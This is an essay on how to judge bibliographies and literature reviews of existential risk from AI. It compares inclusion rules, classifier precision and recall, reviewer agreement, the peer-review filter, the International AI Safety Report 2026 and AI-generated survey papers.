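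The missing critics are harder to explain as oversights. An earlier list, from 2010, covered only the intelligence explosion and expressly excluded existential risk in general, yet it included "Friendly AI is bunk", by the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and two critiques by Hibbard of the institute's proposals. The 2012 bibliography includes none of the three. It also omits Drew McDermott's detailed reply to Chalmers, although four other replies were already in the draft. A reader would find Chalmers's argument but miss one of the most careful objections to it. Muehlhauser could have defended this omission, because McDermott discussed whether an explosion would happen and said little about danger.

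### Separate lists for and against

*List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (Grace, 2022), published by AI Impacts, contains five works, compared with 19 on the list of sources arguing for the risk. Two of the five are a talk and an interview in which Ben Garfinkel asks how sure we can be about AI risk. A debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is rightly on both lists, since each man argued one side.

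Sorting papers by conclusion requires close reading. The list of papers that treat the danger as real includes "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", by Garfinkel and others, a parody that applies sceptics' arguments about intelligence to size and "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Judged by its title alone, it would be listed with the critics. The same list includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is mostly about preventing accidents with machine learning systems and hardly mentions extinction.

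The count of nineteen works against five doesn't measure how scholars are divided, because Grace gives no rule for including a work and marks both lists as incomplete. Only one work, a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, is in both the 2012 bibliography and the 2022 list of arguments for the danger. Most of the works on the newer list hadn't been written by 2012, but Grace also left out older works that argue for the danger at length, such as Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives". A newcomer who read only the 2012 bibliography would get a very different idea of the subject from someone who read only the 2022 list.

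### Many readers and a classifier

Gorm Shackelford and others at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried to make selection less personal. Their bibliography, TERRA, covers all existential and global catastrophic risks, including AI. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020) describes how they built it. They searched Scopus, a database mainly of journal articles, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "doomsday" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They also searched reference lists for a shorter set of phrases, so a paper on AI that never mentions existential risk can still turn up if it cites a work with that phrase in its title.

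Volunteers then read titles and abstracts in random order and marked each work as relevant or irrelevant. To be relevant, a work had to explicitly address a risk that could kill roughly 10 million people or more, for example by discussing its probability or how to manage it. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 works, of which 2,313 had been marked as relevant by at least one person.

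The volunteers often disagreed about which works to accept. At least two people had read 5,961 of the works. At least one reader accepted 1,722 of these, but two or more accepted only 628. The downloadable bibliography includes every work with at least one vote in favour, and requiring two votes would remove almost two thirds of the 1,722. Average agreement was 87% for all the works but only 56% for those that somebody had accepted, because most of the agreement was about obvious rejects. Agreement was higher than average for works on AI.

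CSER's *Key concepts* says volunteers could be too permissive, especially at first, because they didn't want to exclude anything someone might find relevant. CSER later clarified the rules and removed some of the irrelevant works by hand.

Shackelford and colleagues also trained a neural network on the volunteers' decisions, so that it could suggest which unread works were worth checking. Two measures of such a filter are precision, the share of the works it selects that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant works that it selects. Both measures are needed because a filter could achieve perfect recall by selecting everything, or perfect precision by selecting a single relevant work.

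The table shows the results of applying three settings of the network to 2,758 works that nobody had read. The number of relevant works is estimated from the network's performance on works that people had already marked.

| Setting | Abstracts to read | Relevant works found | Precision | Recall | Extra abstracts per extra relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall | 243 | 122 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
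| Medium recall | 696 | 233 | 33% | 75% | 4 |
| High recall | 1,258 | 305 | 24% | 96% | 8 |
| No filter | 2,758 | about 318 | 12% | 100% | about 115 |

Someone who wants a quick overview can use the low-recall setting and find one relevant work for every two abstracts they read. Moving from medium to high recall means reading about eight abstracts for each additional relevant work, which is reasonable for a thorough bibliography. Reading the remaining 1,500 abstracts would turn up only about 13 more works, so it would make sense only if missing a single paper could do real harm.

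These figures are approximate. At the low setting, 122 works and 50% recall imply a total of 244 relevant works, but the high setting implies 318, so at least one estimate is wrong. The estimates also use a strict standard of relevance, which about 11% of works meet. About 23% of the unread works, or 640, would qualify under the one-vote rule used for the downloadable bibliography, and the 96% recall may not apply to them. Recall also doesn't account for works the original search missed. Scopus leaves out forum posts and many books, including *Our Final Century*.

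CSER thinks language models might do this job better but considers it too soon to adopt them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used one to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. When so few papers are relevant, even a low error rate can put many irrelevant ones on the list. If the model wrongly accepted just 1% of the roughly 53,000 irrelevant papers, about 530 of the 2,328 would be mistakes, and precision would be 77%. Anyone using such a list should have people check random samples of both the accepted and rejected papers.

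### Motive as a test

Jess Riedel, now an editor of the Alignment Journal, and Angelica Deibel built the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) to help donors assess organisations. It covers the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society drastically. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of formal research since 2016 by 17 organisations with an interest in safety, which came to about 360 items. They also included about 570 others.

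Riedel and Deibel did not require a paper to mention transformative AI, but they excluded it if someone would probably have written it without any worry about such AI. They wanted to include researchers whose employers would find the subject too strange to mention, without having to list every paper on making software reliable.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, pointed out that the database included one paper by Dan Hendrycks on making image recognition robust but left out another from the same year with about four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, particularly small ones, because they answered emails. He added the missing papers but expected to remove them a year later because they were too concerned with present systems. When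 Steinhardt said that the same standard would exclude about half of DeepMind's papers, Riedel agreed that he would drop most of those too.

Steinhardt was right that judging motive can turn into judging by employer. He asked Riedel to imagine that MIRI had worked on verification (proving that a system has some property) with little success. The database would probably have included MIRI's papers, yet it left out similar work by university researchers that had started a line of research. Riedel accepted that an ideal database would include such influential papers, but he and Deibel lacked the expertise to recognise them and were compiling the database in their spare time. He reasonably asked for a better rule that two non-specialists could apply, and Steinhardt did not have one ready.

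The choice of papers also changed the apparent trend. Formal technical papers from the safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop of 32%. Papers from all organisations fell from 92 to 82, a drop of only 11%, and when Riedel and Deibel included web posts, the total rose. They warned readers not to conclude much from these figures, partly because it takes time to find recent papers.

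The compilers handled doubtful cases well. They kept rejected works in the underlying library with a label, and gave borderline works a different label so that someone could reconsider them. Most compilers discard the works they reject, so nobody can check how they applied their rules.

### The 2012 rule today

Muehlhauser's rule was workable when nearly everyone who wrote about AI risk was considering the same few scenarios. The table applies it to five recent works, including *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025).

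| Work | Include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Yes | A whole book on how AI could cause extinction and how to prevent it |
| Swoboda and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Arguments against the danger are arguments about its likelihood |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Unclear | Civilization might carry on without people in charge of it |
| "Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models" (2025) | Unclear | It is relevant to slowing AI down, but its main subject is computing power |
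| Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) | Unclear | The catastrophes it considers need not end civilization |

*Gradual Disempowerment* shows a gap in the definition. If machines ran the economy and governments while people lost all influence, it is unclear whether "human civilization" would have ended or only come under machine control. A compiler can fix this by adding permanent loss of human control to the definition.

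The paper on computing power by Peter Barnett of MIRI raises the question of how directly a work must concern AI danger to be included. Someone who wants to limit AI by limiting chips needs to know how much computing power it takes to discover better methods, so the paper could count as work on a solution. Muehlhauser might have included it, since he included Hanson's "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which is no closer to the subject. A stricter compiler would require the paper itself to explain its link to the danger, and would leave out work that matters only to people who already accept that danger.

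A compiler could include any company report that assesses a route to the end of civilization, such as AI escaping control, even if it also covers smaller disasters. This rule would admit Anthropic's report, but also dozens of similar ones as companies keep publishing them. One entry for each series would be enough.

### Signs of a biased or neglected list

The date of a bibliography's newest entry is a better guide to whether it is maintained than the compiler's promises. AI Impacts' two lists from August 2022 still carry a notice that they are being actively worked on. The evidence for TERRA is mixed. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* ends with January 2021, but CSER's *All publications* includes an article from 2023, so somebody kept adding works after the updates ended.

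A bibliography that isn't updated becomes less accurate even if nobody writes anything new. Four of the 20 works that appear in both the 2012 draft and MIRI's current list now have different titles. "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", for example, became "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". Ten entries were forthcoming in 2012, and at least five of them came out in 2013 or later.

Lists are easier to keep current when anyone can add to them, but contributors may favour one author or add posts that don't seem to fit. When the compiler of the 2010 list asked for suggestions, the comments included suggestions for seven works by one author, Mark Waser. LessWrong's running list of posts on *AI risk skepticism* is current enough to include a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it also includes a post called "When a Program Learns to Want to Live!!!", whose title doesn't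 sound sceptical.

Bias is harder to see than neglect because a reader can't tell what is missing. A list deserves a closer look if a large share of its works are by the compiler's colleagues, or if its only critics are journalists or bloggers when philosophers and computer scientists have published objections. One test is to ask someone who believes in the danger and someone who doubts it to name ten important works each, without seeing the list. If the list contains nine of the believer's choices and three of the sceptic's, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

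## Judging a literature review of AI danger

A literature review draws conclusions from the works it covers, so it can mislead even if its bibliography is good. The reviewer may misread the works, give weak ones as much weight as strong ones, or claim more than the evidence supports. Readers seldom notice, because they usually read a review instead of the works themselves.

In a systematic review, researchers report how they searched, which works they kept and how they classified them, so that someone else can repeat the process. In a narrative review, they choose and interpret works by judgement. Systematic reviews are better for questions about quantity, such as how much of the literature is about extinction. Narrative reviews can be better for weighing arguments, because the reviewer can spend ten pages on the most important paper. A repeatable procedure doesn't guarantee a correct result,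 since two teams with the same bad search terms will miss the same papers.

### How to check a review

The assessor should first compare the review's question with its conclusion. If the reviewers set out to find which dangers authors discuss but concluded that the danger is small, they answered a question they didn't investigate.

The assessor can test the search as they would a bibliography, by checking it against a list of ten important works. If four are missing, the assessor can then check whether the search terms, the choice of databases or the search's closing date excluded them. The closing date matters more than the publication date, which can be years later.

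The screening counts should add up, and the reviewers should say why they rejected works at each stage. They should also define the categories they sorted the works into, and at least two people should sort the same works separately. Simple percentages exaggerate how well these people agree. Suppose two readers screen 100 papers, both accept 10, both reject 80, and each accepts five that the other rejects. They agree on 90%, but two people who each accepted 15% of the papers at random would agree on 74.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

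kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.155 ÷ 0.255, or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Reviewers can leave out weak studies, give them less weight or describe them separately, but they should say which they did. The assessor can then check whether the conclusion follows from the stronger studies alone.

### Two older reviews

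*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is a narrative review of proposals for dealing with the danger. It sorts them into actions for society, restrictions imposed on an AI from outside, and ways to make an AI safe by design. It includes proposals to do nothing, one of which is to let the machines replace us.

After each group of proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy gave their own opinion and the reasons for it. On formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program will behave as intended, they pointed out that attackers had broken communication protocols that experts had proved secure. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions didn't match how people used the protocols. They thought it might be impossible to prove that an AI would keep respecting human values, but still wanted researchers to try, because they saw no other way to be highly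 confident that a system was safe.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" describes no search procedure, so a reader can't tell what they overlooked. They did admit that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out too late for them to consider. Their reference list relies heavily on a few people. Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote at least 33 of the roughly 314 works, about a tenth. Sotala worked at MIRI, so he was partly reviewing his colleagues' work. These weaknesses do little damage to conclusions that rest on stated reasons. For example, the survey concludes that confining an AI would help with systems of limited intelligence but would be unsafe to rely on for superhuman ones, partly because of commercial pressure to release them. A reader can assess that argument without knowing how many papers agree with it.

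McLean, Read and colleagues followed PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). They searched three databases in August 2020 and selected 16 journal articles, half of them philosophical discussions. They concluded that there was little peer-reviewed work on the subject and that policymakers might therefore not take the danger seriously.

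The review found few articles partly because of its own rules. It excluded conference papers, although it acknowledged that computer scientists normally publish new research in peer-reviewed conference proceedings. Its search terms included "technological explosion", but the usual phrase is "intelligence explosion". Five of the 16 articles came from the reference lists of the others, which suggests that the search had missed a good deal. The draft of the 2012 bibliography, compiled eight years earlier, also listed 16 journal articles.

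McLean and colleagues sorted the dangers into six overlapping categories. They listed an AI escaping its owners' control separately from "existential risks", although such an escape is one of the main ways an existential catastrophe could happen. They did not rate the quality of the articles, and they assumed that artificial general intelligence would be built, so their review can't be used to judge how likely the danger is. Their best observation was that most of the articles did not describe what the imagined system could do or what it was for, which makes a proper risk assessment almost impossible.

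Another review later drew on this one. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the six categories as one of the frameworks in its collection and dates the review to 2023, when it appeared in a printed issue. Readers who find the categories there could easily assume they describe the literature as of 2023, but they describe 16 articles found in 2020.

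### Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh on safety research

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers and found that AI safety is much wider than existential risk. They asked which risks researchers address over the life of an AI system and which remedies they propose. Each paper had to contain a word such as "safe" or "robust" and a word connected with a stage in a system's life. The second requirement excludes very little, because the words include "model", "data" and "system". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then rejected papers that gave no clear safety motive or that applied only to one narrow use.

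Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that their search found 2,666 papers, but it should have found far more. The search term "robust" is one of the most common words in machine learning abstracts, and the two databases cover a huge number of machine learning papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may have narrowed the search in a way they didn't describe. An assessor with access to the databases can check this in a few minutes by rerunning the search.

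The review sorts papers into eight types of risk, adapted from a DeepMind scheme. The smallest type, "undesirable behavior", includes papers that directly discuss existential risk and work on machines that tamper with their own rewards. Papers on AI systems whose goals conflict with human preferences are in another type, "lack of control enforcement", so counting only the smallest type underestimates the amount of research relevant to existential risk.

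Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh admit that their own judgement affected the coding, but think the effect was minimal because they coded so many papers. However, a large sample only cancels out random errors. If a coder always files papers about AI goals under robustness, the results will be as skewed with 383 papers as with 38. They don't report any measure of how often coders agreed, which would have helped show how much individual judgement affected the results.

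The review also predates much of the research on AI safety. Its search ended on 1 November 2023, and by Silva and Oduro's count, 85% of the safety papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2024 and 2025. A new search would probably still find a wide field, since most of the recent papers are about interpretability, testing and training, but that field would differ from the one in the review.

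### Bareis and colleagues on existential risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, asked how authors define AI, how they predict when it might escape human control, and which social and material conditions they consider. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for works that mention AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". At least two of the three reviewers read each paper in the final sample. They call the paper an "integrative narrative review", so it combines a stated search method with free interpretation.

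The table shows how three of the reviews narrowed down what they found.

| Stage | McLean and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Bareis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ended | August 2020 | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| Found in databases | 136 | Not reported | 233 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 97 | 2,666 | 188 |
| Left after reading titles and abstracts | 17 | Not reported | 110 |
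| Added by following references | 5 | 117, before screening | None |
| Final sample | 16 | 383 | 81 |

Bareis and colleagues found a fragmented literature full of bold claims with little support. Many authors never defined artificial general intelligence, and some assumed that machines would become conscious as their performance improved. Others calculated probabilities of disaster, which made guesses look precise. Hardly anyone discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the predicted disasters were closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize.

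Some of this criticism is fair. A paper that infers a general ability to outwit humanity from a high score in a game has skipped most of the argument, and a forecast that ignores the supply of chips is incomplete. But Bareis and colleagues rarely say how common these faults are. They use expressions such as "many papers" and "a considerable proportion", which could mean 20 of the 81 papers or 60. They did publish the list of papers, so other researchers can count how many have each fault.

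The review also misstates who believes what. It attributes to both Hanson and Yudkowsky the view that advanced AI will depend on an unprecedented new idea, but the two are known for a long debate on this question, in which Yudkowsky stressed such breakthroughs and Hanson opposed him. It also says that the investor Marc Andreessen's political connections helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI might kill everyone. Errors like these make it sensible to check a sample of the review's other descriptions against the original papers.

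### What the peer-review filter does

The reviews by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh and by Bareis and colleagues both relied mainly on databases of peer-reviewed work, which leave out forums. One good reason for this is that a reviewer who can choose freely among blog posts can make any field look foolish, so a critic who sticks to journals is arguably being generous. A database search also has a definite boundary, unlike a forum, and three people can read 81 papers properly. McLean and colleagues add that governments and international bodies often base decisions on peer-reviewed research, so it is useful to know what that research contains.

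The main argument against admitting only peer-reviewed journal articles is that this excludes much of the work people are arguing about. By McLean and colleagues' count, such articles made up fewer than a third of Sotala and Yampolskiy's 314 references, so the rule would have removed at least 210 of them. It would exclude *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and the discussions on the AI Alignment Forum.

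The filter affects the two conclusions differently. The table assumes that 20 of the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed are mainly about existential risk, and that 54 of the papers Bareis and colleagues reviewed make unsupported claims. Both figures are invented because neither review gives such a figure. The numbers of works added from outside the filter are also invented.

| What is being measured | In the filtered sample | Added works | Share among the added works | Share in the enlarged sample |
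|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about existential risk | 20 of 383 (5%) | 300 | 50% | 25% |
| Mainly about existential risk | 20 of 383 (5%) | 300 | 80% | 38% |
| Makes unsupported claims | 54 of 81 (67%) | 100 | 30% | 46% |
| Makes unsupported claims | 54 of 81 (67%) | 100 | 90% | 80% |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review probably undercounts work on existential risk, because so much of it first appears on forums and as preprints. Including that work could multiply the topic's share several times, but their finding that hundreds of papers deal with other safety problems would still hold. The 383 papers are weaker evidence of what the whole AI safety community works on.

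Leaving out forum posts could have biased the review by Bareis and colleagues in either direction, because forums contain careful reports never sent to a journal as well as many hasty posts. The effect is much clearer on their complaint that authors ignore material conditions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a long report that forecast powerful AI from the price of computing, improvements in software and how much companies would be willing to spend. It is one of the most discussed works on the subject, but it was never a journal article. The complaint is therefore wrong about the literature as a whole, though it may well be right about the 81 papers in the review.

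Bareis and colleagues chose the filter because they expected the databases' strict standards to ensure rigorous scrutiny, including of arguments. But if the papers are as poor as they say, indexing did not guarantee good arguments, and the main reason for excluding everything else no longer holds. They acknowledge that critics of existential risk research seem to publish elsewhere, which means the filter also excluded some work by their allies.

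As a compromise, reviewers could run the database search as before and add a second sample from outside it, such as the 50 non-peer-reviewed works that the first sample cites most. They could code both samples the same way and report the results separately. Readers who trust only peer review could then ignore the second sample, and everyone else could see how it changed the results.

### When a weak sample shows a weak claim

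A claim is as strong as the best argument for it, no matter how many bad arguments have also been made for it. Mathematicians have received many wrong proofs of theorems that turned out to be true. If 80 of the 81 papers were worthless and the other contained a sound argument that AI endangers humanity, it would still be right to conclude that it does.

Bareis and colleagues looked for patterns across the sample, a method that suits describing a literature but is a poor way to test its best argument. They quote the philosopher Leonard Dung's conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, but don't say which of his premises is false, so their reply counts as a dismissal under the grades used earlier for critics' replies. They engage far more with David Thorstad's objections to the intelligence explosion, describing them at some length and with approval.

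A poor sample can still be evidence against a claim if it would probably have included a good argument for the claim. Suppose reviewers would recognise a sound defence of the claim if they read it, and there is a 50% chance that somebody has written one. If such a defence had a 40% chance of being in the databases they searched and they find none, the probability that one exists falls only to about 38%. If it had a 90% chance of being there, the probability would fall to about 9%. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be a serious problem for defenders of AI risk research, and they have an interest in having one done.

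Bareis and colleagues say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Their policy argument is that attention is limited and present harms need it. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is, and showing that other papers reason poorly doesn't provide one.

### The International AI Safety Report

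Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. A team of more than 30 people, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, wrote this very large narrative review from research published before December 2025. Its introduction describes a broad range of scientific, technical and economic evidence, but it does not describe a search that an outsider could repeat.

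The writers did not require sources to be peer-reviewed. The first edition, from January 2025, listed signs of a good source, such as a clear description of methods and an honest discussion of objections. It also marked a reference with an asterisk if an AI company had published it, or if at least half of a preprint's authors worked for such companies. In the new edition's table of example AI systems, 31 of the 39 references have an asterisk, because companies are usually the only source of information about their own models. Requiring peer review would have removed most of the table. With the asterisks, readers can see which references came from people with an interest in the result and decide how much that matters.

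The report also separates strong evidence from weak. It says that the evidence on AI-generated media and security flaws is now robust, while evidence on dangers from future systems comes from models, laboratory studies and theory. Bareis and colleagues would call much of the evidence on future systems speculative. The report includes it because of the "evidence dilemma": officials may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. This is a good reason to report weak evidence, provided that readers can tell which evidence is weak.

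Experts outside the team reviewed early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. The reviewers had very different opinions. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is best understood as a normal technology. Kasirzadeh was one of the writers. Bengio, who as chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, has publicly warned about extinction, which is a reason to involve people with different opinions.

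Reviewers could not insist on changes. The writers accepted comments "where appropriate", and the report names the reviewers but not which of their objections were rejected. It also states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so a newspaper would be wrong to write that "100 experts agree". The report's own wording is a little careless on this point. Its introduction counts over 100 experts as part of the writing team, but its description of the process says that about 30 people wrote it and the others guided them.

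Where experts disagree, the 2026 International AI Safety Report usually describes the range of opinion. It says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, and it illustrates this with four OECD scenarios and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Nearly everyone can accept that all three outcomes are plausible, so the statement is fair but not very informative. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with the same problem by giving words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An assessor who quotes an AI report should look for a number behind words like "plausible" and say so if there isn't one.

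The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The writers dropped these topics to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, and because a United Nations panel was going to consider AI's wider effects. The omission is not evidence that the experts had stopped worrying about them.

Even a careful review goes out of date quickly. The report says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but by late 2026 this no longer described them well. Its judgement that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control refers to the systems of late 2025, so anyone who cites it should give that date.

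### Surveys written by machines

Language models have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a literature review. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) compares the growing number of such papers to an attack that disables a website by flooding it with requests. Many of these surveys look comprehensive but repeat one another, and some contain invented material. Between 2020 and 2024, arXiv received about 10,000 computer science papers with words such as "survey", "review" or "overview" in their titles.

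Under the rule in *Attention Authors*, computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. Aaron Tay's *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles* quotes arXiv's explanation that it faced an "unmanageable influx" of papers that had become "fast and easy to write", many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Acceptance by a workshop generally doesn't meet this requirement, which matters for AI safety because much of the field's work appears at workshops.

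The rule is practical because moderators can check an acceptance letter much faster than they can judge a 60-page survey. But if the problem is machine-written papers, the rule is poorly targeted. It doesn't cover original research papers, and machine-written ones probably outnumber machine-written reviews by almost six to one. Yet it does affect people who write their own position papers. The Computers and Society category, which contains a good deal of work on AI governance, could lose up to half its papers.

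Reviews will also reach readers later. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review was available on arXiv, but under its present rule a journal or conference would have had to accept the review first. Authors who don't want to wait will post their reviews and position papers on forums or their own websites, so future reviewers who search arXiv to fill the gaps in Scopus will miss more of the debate about existential risk.

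Machine-written surveys can distort later reviews in another way. If ten surveys repeat a claim from one experiment, a careless reviewer will count ten sources in its favour. McLean and colleagues avoided this by excluding reviews. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included them and found that literature reviews made up a substantial part of safety research. That was a fair description in 2023, but anyone who repeats the study should count reviews separately, or the topics that are easiest to summarise will seem to be the most studied.

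An assessor can test a suspicious survey by checking some of its references at random. If 10 of its 200 references are invented, a check of 20 has about a two in three chance of finding at least one. Reading a few of the real ones also helps, because a language model can cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. To test the survey's categories, two people who know the subject can each use them to sort the same dozen papers. If their answers rarely match, the categories probably mean very little.

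*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community* proposes replacing many one-off surveys with "Dynamic Live Surveys", online collections updated by software and corrected by experts, with a record of every change. This would suit AI risk research, where reviews are often out of date when they appear. It would also make disputes about selection easier to follow, because readers could see who removed a paper and when. But the collections would need experts willing to maintain them for years, usually without pay. They would also need fixed, dated versions, so that anyone citing a collection can show what it contained at the time.
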